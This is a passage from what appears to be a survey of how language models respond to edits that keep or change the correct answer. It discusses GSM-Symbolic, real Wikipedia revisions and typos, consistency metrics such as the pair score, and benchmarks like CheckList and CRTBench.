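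A model that overlooked the contradiction could also have found the old answer in the unchanged passage. A second experiment therefore changes the passage. A program finds the text that supports the answer, and a model rewrites it to contradict what models are likely to have learned, for example by replacing "Dubai" with "Mars". DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30%. Rewriting the passage around a randomly chosen new answer lowered the score less. However, the most contradictory rewrites may well be the least believable, and a reader has some reason to doubt a passage that moves a Dubai landmark to Mars.

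### GSM-Symbolic: both classes of edit in one test

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The gold answer changes with the numbers but not with the names. A variant, GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant clause that also leaves the answer unchanged. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

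The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

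The irrelevant clause lowered scores by far the most. It leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that subtracts the small kiwis is not repeating an old answer. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed names and numbers separately, new numbers lowered scores, but new names left them close to the originals. They suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

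New numbers are a weak test of that claim, because the original method still works. A model that has memorized how to solve the kiwi problem only has to repeat the steps with other numbers. In the altered riddles, the original method no longer works. The small drop could mean that a model had memorized some of the final answers, but Mirzadeh and colleagues do not count how often it gave the original problem's answer.

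A few entries in their full results also look like copying errors. The base Gemma 7B solved 50% of the original problems and the instruction-tuned version solved 33%, but both are listed at exactly 25.6% on the new versions, with the same standard deviation. Four other pairs of models match in the same way. The largest apparent loss in the table, 24 points for the base Gemma 7B, comes from one of these entries.

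### A second look at the statistics

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models, all with open weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. They found a statistically significant change between the original problems and the new versions in only 8 of them.

Their method takes into account that the 5,000 new versions come from only 100 problems. A hard problem tends to be hard in all 50 of its versions, so 50 wrong answers to one problem are much weaker evidence than wrong answers to 50 different problems. For each language model, they fit the equation

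log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate number for each of the 100 problems that represents how easy it is. The effect of the new versions is b. If b is −0.4, the odds of a correct answer fall by a third, which would take a model from 85% to about 79%.

To see whether b could be due to chance, they draw 100 problems at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and refit the equation. They do this 2,000 times. If b is negative nearly every time, the drop probably doesn't depend on which problems happened to be in the test.

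With 20 models and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so eight suggest a real effect in some models. The other 12 models may also have dropped, because each model's original score rests on only 100 answers. At 85% accuracy, such a score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a real loss of four or five points could easily go undetected.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a problem. The kiwi problem, with 44 and 58, scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.40, and replacing 44 with 440 would add exactly 1. When they included this measure in the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

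Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this problem and concluded that the numbers were not large enough to matter. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its calculations right on the original test and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by a little over 2 points. The score actually fell by about 8 points, so arithmetic may explain part of the drop but probably not most of it.

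When a model is asked for a short computer program instead of a worked solution, the computer does most of the arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model from 2023, no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote programs, but it still did when the researchers only reworded the worked examples in the prompt, so its problem was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did worse on the new versions only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little or no effect on them. Długosz and colleagues could explain these two cases only by patterns learnt in training.

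Before this re-evaluation, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Konstantinov had made a similar criticism in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had compared the 50 scores on new versions with the original score as if the original score were exact. Their critics pointed out that it is itself an estimate from 100 answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a school problem solves it whatever the names are, and someone who doesn't understand it always fails. In symbols,

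P(new version correct | original correct) = 1 and P(new version correct | original wrong) = 0.

The models' answers do not follow this pattern, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as evidence against true understanding.

The reply shows that the models are inconsistent. But a model that understands every problem and slips 3% of the time would also be inconsistent, and so would most people, as Mirzadeh and colleagues partly concede. Inconsistency also does not show that new versions are harder for models than familiar ones, and only that would be evidence of memorization. Długosz and colleagues did not test irrelevant clauses, so their re-evaluation does not address the large losses those clauses caused.

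### Telling the explanations apart

A model may answer an altered problem incorrectly because it reproduced the standard solution, treated the change as the asker's mistake, faced harder arithmetic, or was given ambiguous wording. The effect of a given control would depend on which of these caused the error.

| Cause of the error | Same altered problem told as a new story | Note that the unusual wording is intended | Computer does the arithmetic |
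|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled solution | Error disappears | Error mostly remains | Error remains |
| Guess that the asker made a slip | Error disappears | Error disappears | Error remains |
| Harder arithmetic | Error remains | Error remains | Error disappears |
| Ambiguous wording | Disappears only if the new story is clearer | Error may remain | Error remains |

The new story is the most useful control, because a model that does not recognize the problem has no stock solution to recall and no reason to treat the wording as a mistake. Malek and colleagues wrote such stories for 64 of their 97 altered puzzles. One story replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both become fans of the third. Every model they tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on the new stories than on the altered puzzles. The models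 could therefore do the reasoning the altered puzzles required, at least some of the time.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Malek and colleagues kept altered puzzles that models had failed and new stories that a model had solved. This selection would produce some gap even if familiarity had no effect.

Their control is also more informative than the paraphrase tests for memorized wording, because here the unfamiliar version raised the models' scores.

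A model that gives the standard answer to an altered problem may be recalling a memorized solution, or it may be assuming the asker made a mistake. Researchers can help separate these explanations by telling the model to take the wording literally. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a similar prompt, which forbade memorized solutions and "standard" interpretations. It raised the accuracy of five small open models by 5 to 10 points, but the best reached only 56%, so assuming the asker made a mistake probably explains only a minority of their errors. The prompt also told the models to read the problem twice and check their work, which may account for some of the gain.

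Ambiguous wording can't explain most of the errors behind a score as low as Claude Opus 4.6's 34.6% on the altered riddles. The question "How is this possible?" does hint at a trick, even when there is none, as when a cowboy arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday. But people who saw the same question answered about four in five altered riddles correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better.

### Models that reason before answering

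Extra reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice the changed detail and to argue it away. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle is changed to start with a "permanently infertile" pair. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits never grows. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as too trivial, took the phrase to mean "temporarily infertile", and used the Fibonacci numbers.

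In *Phantom Recall*, the reasoning models outscored the others from the same companies by 30 points for OpenAI, 10 for Google and 8 for Anthropic. The comparisons are between different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, so the gains may have causes other than reasoning.

Avena and colleagues tested eight models with and without reasoning on 20 counterintuitive probability problems. Reasoning helped every model except Mistral Large 3, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84%. But only one of the problems is known to reverse a famous answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning stops models from giving the famous answer to an altered problem. On visual puzzles, *TuringSpace* (2026) found that when three recent open models reasoned at length, they tended to justify a wrong initial belief, often by assuming how such puzzles usually work.

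## Evidence from edits that people really make

An edit is natural if people make it for reasons other than testing a model, whether or not it changes the gold answer. Only natural edits can show how often a weakness would cause errors in ordinary use. An edited riddle about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday is a valid test case, but hardly anyone would give it to a chatbot except as a test.

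Researchers often use "natural" more loosely. Some apply it to any edit a person writes, even one written for a test, and others apply it to a real misspelling that a program inserts into an unrelated sentence.

### Wikipedia revisions

Many reading-comprehension tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps the earlier versions of its articles. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used these versions to build a label-preserving test:

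1. **Compare revisions.** A program compares each revision of an article with the one before it and keeps the paragraphs that an editor modified, if both versions have more than 500 characters.
2. **Match the passages.** If the earlier version is a passage in the test, the later version replaces it. If there are several matches, the program picks one at random.
3. **Check the answer.** The program keeps a question only if all its gold answers still appear in the new version. For an unanswerable question, it looks for the plausible wrong answers that the dataset lists.

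The last check is weak. If an editor changed the bridge's opening date to 1937 but 1932 still appeared elsewhere in the passage, the item would pass with the wrong gold answer.

Wu and colleagues tested 42 models on nine datasets, though not every model on every dataset. Sixteen were of the BERT generation, four were versions of Flan-T5, and 22 were newer language models, including GPT-4o. The drops on SQuAD were small. The BERT-generation models lost 0.2% to 1.5% of their F1 scores, where a 1% loss takes a score from 90 to 89.1. Most of the newer models tested on the full sets lost similar amounts, two results improved slightly, and the largest loss was 5.4%, for Falcon-7B.

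These averages combine changes in both directions. On SQuAD 2.0, Wu and colleagues found 210 pairs of passages where the edit turned a right answer wrong and 85 where it turned a wrong answer right. They counted a pair in the first group if one older model's answer changed this way, but required two models for the second, so the figures understate how often edits helped. All sixteen older models did worse on answerable questions after the edits, while ten did better on unanswerable ones. The edits may have made those ten more likely to reply that a question had no answer.

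Annotators sorted the edits into eight categories, such as copy editing, adding content, updating facts and vandalism. A second annotator labelled a fifth of the cases in which models had failed or stayed correct, and the agreement was 0.82 F1. Copy editing contributed to more than 40% of the failures, but it was also common where models stayed correct. The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the sentence with the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures but in 71.5% of the cases where every older model stayed correct.

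Some of these natural edits resemble the distractors that researchers build. In one example, the correct answer to the question "Which Goldman Sachs chief executive attended the University of Chicago?" is Jon Corzine. The replacement passage adds nine names to a list of alumni, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who runs another company. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B both changed their answers to Winkelreid.

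### Larger drops, and doubts about them

Wu and colleagues also built two "challenge" sets from edits that had made at least one older model fail. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1, and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the 442 from SQuAD 2.0. These drops don't measure how often ordinary edits cause failures, because the sets exclude questions on which no older model had failed. The selection also favoured whichever direction of change between two versions caused more failures.

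Invalid items may explain much of the drop. Two people answered the questions for the 210 failures using only the edited passages, and a third settled disagreements. They gave the gold answer 86% of the time. If the challenge sets are similar, a person's score on them could fall by as much as 14 points, and no score from Flan-T5 or the newer models fell by more than that. Some of the 14% must be ordinary human mistakes, so the models may still read these passages less well than people do, but the drops alone don't show that they do.

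Thirteen newer models lost more performance on seven other datasets. The average loss was 3.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 4.7% on HotpotQA, between 8.6% and 12.7% on four others, and 22.2% on DROP. Wu and colleagues report no human check of these items. Checking that the original answer still appears in the passage is also a poor way to tell whether it is still correct in DROP, where many answers are counts. If the answer is 3 field goals and an editor adds a fourth, the correct answer becomes 4, but the digit 3 may well remain somewhere in the text.

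The paper uses thirteen kinds of synthetic edit, such as random letter swaps and deleted words, to train models. It does not compare how much synthetic and natural edits lower models' scores. Training on synthetic edits made the older models more robust to natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. Part of an apparent gain in robustness can come from doing worse on the original passages. Training DistilBERT on natural edits raised its F1 on the edited passages of the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set from 47.6 to 51.9, but lowered its F1 on the originals from 70.5 to 63.4.

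### Typing errors

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) directly compares natural and synthetic errors. Three people retyped 1,190 SQuAD questions without seeing what they were typing, so they couldn't correct their slips. A program also put typos into the same questions, giving each word a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by a neighbouring one on the keyboard. In a separate test, people and a computer voice read the questions aloud, and Google's speech recognizer transcribed them. The table gives F1 scores.

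| Model | Original | Retyped by people | Typos from a program | Spoken by people | Spoken by a computer voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.7 | 81.8 | 73.6 | 67.1 | 77.0 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 81.4 |

The synthetic test overstated the harm from typing and understated the harm from speech. Much of the overstatement for typing comes from the amount of noise, since the program damaged 24% of the words and the typists 7%. Per damaged word, the program's typos harmed BERT slightly more than the typists' did, and harmed RoBERTa about twice as much. In a sample of 50 questions that BERT no longer answered correctly once a person or the computer voice had spoken them, 28% had become meaningless, so nobody could have answered them.

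A program can produce more realistic errors if it uses the rates at which people make them. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) estimated these rates from texts that people had written and others had corrected. Their program covers eight kinds of error, including spelling, punctuation and word order, and has separate settings for different groups of writers. Errors affected 4.7% of the words in essays by native English-speaking students, 15.6% in Czech web discussions, and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech.

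The performance of the models that Náplava and colleagues tested fell roughly in proportion to the share of words with errors, and the mix of errors mattered much less. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to the typos in *Brittlebench*, which are about ten times as frequent as the errors in the English students' essays. If its losses were also proportional, it would lose about 0.4 points at the students' rate. This is a rough guess, because Náplava and colleagues tested much older models and put errors in no more than 30% of words.

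They also tested a translation system on 2,223 sentences that users had typed into a translation website. It scored 43.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and 50.9 after people had corrected the sentences. Training on the simulated errors raised the score on the uncorrected sentences to 47.0, closing about half of the gap, so the simulated errors must have had much in common with real ones.

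More recent studies have mostly placed realistic errors in existing test items. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected pairs of words that differed by one letter between versions of Wikipedia pages, and inserted the supposed misspellings into tests in six languages. Nine models each lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average across the languages and three tasks, one of which used simulated typos. Some of the pairs are not misspellings. In one German pair, "hören" (hear) becomes "hörten" (heard), a change of tense that could alter the answer to some questions.

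*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* is another such study.

This 2025 paper simulates typing errors based on the keyboard layouts of several languages. The larger models were not reliably more robust among the 18 open models it tests.

A typo can also change what a text says. To write Japanese, people usually type the sound of a word and let software convert it into characters, so the input "sanka" can come out as "participation" or "oxidation". *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven models of up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions with simulated conversion and keyboard errors. Swapped or wrong keys consistently lowered accuracy. Replacing a word with another that sounds the same had little effect, perhaps because the unaltered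 answer options showed which word was meant.

Some misspellings have more than one plausible correction, and the best reply is to ask what the user meant. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes training on 10,000 prompts of this kind, because silently correcting the word can change the request. A test that treats every typo as label-preserving would mark a sensible clarifying question as an error.

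### What people ask a chatbot

Real conversations have no gold answers, so *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people questions from MMLU and let them consult GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B in their own words. The participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in ordinary testing, in which the user closely repeats the question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues also examined over 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own, and found that GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of them. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first message was not a close rewording of the question. Often the user had asked a related but different question or left out essential information, such as a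 number in a math problem.

People make these edits naturally, but the edits may change the gold answer. If a user leaves out a necessary number, for example, the right response is to ask for it. The percentages also depend on how GPT-4o sorted the conversations. All 300 conversations ended in a wrong answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

### When the label comes after the edit

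In most tests, researchers decide in advance whether an edit should keep the gold answer. For *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) had crowd workers determine the answer after the edit. Their dataset, sometimes called Natural-Perturbed-QA, starts from BoolQ. Workers saw a passage, a question and its answer, and tried to flip the answer by adding or removing up to four words in the question. Other workers then answered each new question, and the researchers dropped those that the passage did not answer or on which people disagreed.

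The answer to the original question, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?", is no. Editing it to "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" changes the answer to yes, but editing it to the ungrammatical "There be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" leaves the answer as no. Independent readers assign the final label, so a failed attempt to flip the answer becomes a valid label-preserving item instead of a mislabelled one. The finished dataset has 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups.

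RoBERTa's score fell from 86.1% on the original questions to 68.7% on the edited ones, which were no harder for people (89.0% and 89.4%). The edits are "natural" only in the sense that people wrote them. The workers were also encouraged to keep editing until RoBERTa had low confidence in the right answer, so 68.7% is not an estimate of its accuracy on questions that users would ask.

Training on both the original and the edited questions raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited ones to 81.1% and lowered its accuracy on the originals by only 0.6 points. This fits the earlier theory that the trade-off comes from training on edits whose labels nobody has checked.

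People also make label-changing edits when they revise ordinary text. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) describes a search through about 200 million Wikipedia revisions for edits that change a fact. The resulting dataset pairs claims with sentences from before and after an edit. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports extracting 5,227 pairs from that dataset's test items in which the same claim has a different label only because a number in the evidence changed. These pairs are the natural counterpart of changing 1932 to 1937. However, a third of the full dataset consists of revisions that annotators wrote for it.

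### The cost of using public text

Edits that change the gold answer are rare in naturally occurring text, so researchers have to search through many others to find them. People then have to determine the new answer for each one.

Public revision histories may also be in a model's training data. The model may even have seen the edited version rather than the original, so familiarity could enlarge or hide a drop in performance. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, examined this with eight models whose training data are public. Depending on the model and dataset, 0.2% to 8.7% of the edited paragraphs appeared word for word in the training data. An exact search misses near-copies, which are common among Wikipedia revisions.

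The models' accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the versions in the training data, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on some of the least similar. The 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which may be partly because the researchers left out questions that a model answered correctly without the passage. BoolQ answers are yes or no, so a model that ignores an unfamiliar passage and repeats the answer it gave without the passage will always be wrong on the remaining questions.

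### Estimating failures in use

Natural edits let researchers estimate how often a weakness would cause errors in practice. If a kind of edit occurs in a share q of inputs and raises the error rate by d when it occurs, it adds q × d to the overall error rate. For example, a typo that occurs in half of all messages and causes errors 5% of the time adds 2.5 percentage points, while an attack that causes errors 80% of the time but matches only one message in 100,000 adds 0.0008 percentage points.

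The retyped questions in *NoiseQA* allow a similar calculation with real values. About 52% of the questions had at least one changed character, and BERT lost 2.8 F1 points over the whole set, or roughly 5.5 points per changed question. This estimate applies to typists who could not see what they typed, and people who can see and correct their typing would presumably make fewer errors.

The Wikipedia results need a different adjustment, because the test counts every revision equally. A vandalized paragraph may last a few minutes while a copy-edited one lasts several years, so an estimate for readers should weight each version by how often people see it. The estimate would still cover only label-preserving edits, because the program discards passages that no longer contain the answer. The collection of fact-changing revisions can't fill this gap by itself, because its makers searched for such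 edits without measuring how often they occur.

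## Scoring both kinds of edit on the same items

Two faulty models, like the extreme readers described earlier, could both correctly answer "Did the bridge open before 1935?" for the original passage. The repeating model always keeps its first answer, while the switching model changes its answer after every edit.

| Version of the passage | Gold answer | Repeating model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
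| Original, with 1932 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "brigde" for "bridge" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "1937" for "1932" | No | Yes | No |

The repeating model passes every label-preserving test on items it originally answered correctly. The switching model passes every label-changing test on such items, because a yes-or-no question has only one other answer. Each model gets two of the three versions of these items right, so they have the same average accuracy, but neither gets all three right.

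Separate tests for each class of edit would expose both models but not every mixture of them. Suppose a third model repeats its answer on half the items and switches on the other half. It scores 50% on each test, and so does a fourth model that handles both edits correctly on half the items and neither on the rest. To tell them apart, researchers have to count the items on which a model handles both edits correctly, which is none for the third model and half for the fourth.

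Some real systems behave much like the repeating model. Niu and Bansal tested DynoNet, a dialogue system in which two bots chat to find the one entry their private lists share. Adding a negation or replacing words with their antonyms had no effect, because DynoNet used only the entities mentioned in each message.

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) shows how much credit a model can earn without reading the passage. Crowd workers edited Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. One edit rewords the negation, another changes what it applies to, and a third removes it. The same question goes with the original and all three edited versions. A baseline that always gives the most common answer was right on both the original and the reworded passage for 51.5% of the questions. It was right on both the original and the passage without the negation for only 8.7%, and on all four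 versions for 1.35%.

### CheckList

An early framework with tests for both kinds of behaviour is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing. Testers list the abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or typos, and write up to three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with gold answers, such as "The food is not poor" for a model that judges sentiment.
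- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output the same, such as changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive.

In November 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

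Invariance and directional tests don't need gold answers, so testers can run them on any text they have. But a model can pass while being wrong both before and after the edit, as with the invariance score in the legal study. The repeating model would also pass the negative-phrase test, because a model fails that test only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

Other directional tests are stricter. If two questions about Donald Trump are duplicates and the name changes in only one, they are no longer duplicates. If a name changes in both questions, the answer should stay the same. BERT failed the first kind of test 35.1% of the time and the second 11.8% of the time. But CheckList reports a failure rate for each test separately, so it doesn't show how often a model would pass both tests on the same item.

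### The pair score and its bounds

The pair score is the share of items on which a model is right on both the original and the edited version. Gardner and colleagues apply the same rule to whole contrast sets and call it contrast consistency. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, write it as

consistency = |{B ∈ 𝓑 : ŷ(x) = y(x) for every x in B}| / |𝓑|,

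where 𝓑 is the collection of families, B is one family, ŷ(x) is the model's answer to version x, and y(x) is the gold answer.

A model's accuracy on each version limits its pair score without fixing it. Let a be its accuracy on the originals and b its accuracy on the edited versions. The pair score can't exceed the smaller of the two, because a model has to get both versions right to pass a pair. It is lowest when the errors never fall on the same pair. The model then fails (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the pairs and passes the remaining a + b − 1. So

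max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ pair score ≤ min(a, b).

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.80, the pair score lies between 70% and 80%. The table shows three ways the errors could be distributed across 100 pairs.

| | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Only the original right | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Only the edited version right | 0 | 8 | 10 |
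| Neither right | 10 | 2 | 0 |

A reader who knew only the average accuracy, 85%, could say no more than that the pair score lies between 70% and 85%.

Comparing the pair score with a × b, the score expected if errors on the two versions were independent, can reveal a model that ignores the edit. Pair scores are often above a × b because some items are hard in both versions. But suppose a model answers "yes" to everything, the correct answer is "yes" for half the original items, and every edit reverses the correct answer. The model is 50% accurate on each version, so independent errors would give a pair score of 25%. Its actual pair score is 0 because it gets exactly one version of each item right.

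Johnson and Marasović turn this comparison into a measure they call relative consistency. Suppose there are n pairs and a model gives r right answers in total. There are C(2n, r) ways to distribute those answers over the 2n versions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The number of ways that produce exactly c passed pairs is

C(n, c) · C(n − c, r − 2c) · 2^(r − 2c).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the passed pairs. The second counts the ways to choose which of the other pairs get one right answer each, and the third counts the ways to choose which version in each of those pairs is answered correctly. Relative consistency is the share of all the ways to distribute the model's right answers that give no more passed pairs than the model achieved. With two pairs and two right answers, there are six ways, and two of them put both right answers in the same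 pair. A model that passes one pair therefore has a relative consistency of 100%, and a model that passes none has 4/6, or 67%.

Two of the models tested on expert contrast sets had almost the same pair score, 17.3% for the grammar program and 17.6% for the model that applies a passage to a new situation. The grammar program's average accuracy was 55.3%, so independent errors would have given it a pair score of about 30%. The other model's average accuracy was 40.1%, which would have given about 16%. Relative consistency was close to 0 for the grammar program and 97.8% for the other model. So the grammar program was often right on only one version because it gave both the same analysis, which fits the earlier evidence that it did not use the words after "with".

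Relative consistency can't replace the pair score. A model with 65% accuracy and a 45% pair score has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while a model with 75% accuracy and a 55% pair score has a relative consistency of 37.1%, even though the second is the better model. The relative consistency calculation also treats all items as equally hard.

### Telling the two faults apart

A failed pair doesn't show whether a model repeats its answer too readily or changes it too readily. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) measures these faults separately, using logic problems that the model first answered correctly. Inertia is how often the model wrongly repeats its old answer after a label-changing edit, and over-flip is how often it changes its answer after a label-preserving edit.

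The repeating model has an inertia of 1 and an over-flip of 0, and the switching model has the reverse. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both had an inertia of 0.6 and an over-flip of 0. Phi-4-mini had an inertia of 0.2 and an over-flip of 0.1. Each of these small models answered only 20 or 30 problems, so the rates are rough. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, also had an over-flip of 0, but it answered "Uncertain" after every edit.

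Some edits change what a negation applies to. They allow a closer comparison because the same kind of edit sometimes keeps the answer and sometimes changes it. In one passage, selling alcohol and transporting it outside the home were both illegal. After the edit, only selling it was illegal, so the answers to questions about transport changed while those about sales stayed the same. Ravichander and colleagues looked at the questions that their best model, a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, had answered correctly for the original passage. After the edit, the model correctly answered 91.0% of those whose answer stayed the same, but only 63.2% of those whose answer changed.

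Thatikonda and colleagues found a similar gap on logic problems, where they also tested single edits that change the answer. On FOLIO, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose 3.6 points when the edit kept the answer and fell 23.3 points when the edit changed it. The model gave the original answer after 27.5% of the label-changing edits. Qwen3-4B lost almost as much accuracy, 22.7 points, but gave the original answer after only 15.9% of these edits, so more of its loss probably came from failed reasoning.

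### Why larger families have lower scores

The bounds extend to families of k versions. The family score is at most the lowest accuracy on any version, and at least the sum of the accuracies minus (k − 1), or 0 if that is negative. Five versions at 98% each therefore give a family score between 90% and 98%. If the errors are independent, the score is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and the same model would score about 96% on pairs and 82% on families of ten. Scores from families of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

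Small differences in accuracy also grow when a model has to get every wording of an item right. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) gave nine models 50 true mathematical theorems, each in about seven wordings. Accuracy ranged from 86.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4% for DeepSeek V3, while the family score, the share of theorems a model got right in every wording, ranged from 50% to 82%. To test how much of this 32-point gap accuracy alone could explain, they shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the items and recalculated the family scores. The gap was then 40 points, so the difference in accuracy is more than enough to explain the original gap. The real family scores were about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average, because a model's errors tended to fall on the same theorems.

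A fairer comparison uses only the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 answered at least one rewording incorrectly for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. This controls for difficulty but not for the number of rewordings per theorem, and each extra rewording is another chance to fail.

All the theorems were true, so a model that always answered "true" would have had a perfect score. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false counterpart to each theorem, for example by dropping a condition, and reworded the counterparts too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every wording correctly for 74% of the true theorems and 86% of the false ones. For Haiku, the figures were 50% and 82%. These figures imply that Sonnet judged every wording of both the theorem and its counterpart correctly for between 60% and 74% of the theorems, and Haiku for between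 32% and 50%, so Sonnet did better on the pairs.

### CRTBench

CRTBench, from July 2026, applies both kinds of edit to every base question. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 base questions from templates, 50 for each of seven kinds of reasoning, and added four rewrites to each. For example, all five versions of one question include the fact that it is raining.

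| Version | Rule | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

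Some families use two other rewrites that keep the answer. One applies De Morgan's laws (for example, "not both" means the same as "at least one is not"), and the other rephrases words such as "all" and "some". Only the negation flip is meant to reverse the answer, except when the gold answer is "Cannot be determined", which stays the same.

Gu and Chen checked all the base questions by hand. After adding the rewrites, they checked whether each one kept or reversed the answer as intended, and corrected wrong labels and awkward wording. They did not measure agreement between checkers. They also did not test people on the questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

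The labels also let a model pass one family, about a common fallacy, by always answering "no". The original question asks whether an animal must be a dog because it is a mammal, and the negation flip asks whether we can rule out that it is a dog. All five gold answers in the family are "no". If the other 49 fallacy families follow the same pattern, a model that always answers "no" would score 14% on the whole benchmark.

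The table shows the results in percent, from runs in April 2026. A model passes a family only if all five answers are right.

| Model | Base questions | Families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
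| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

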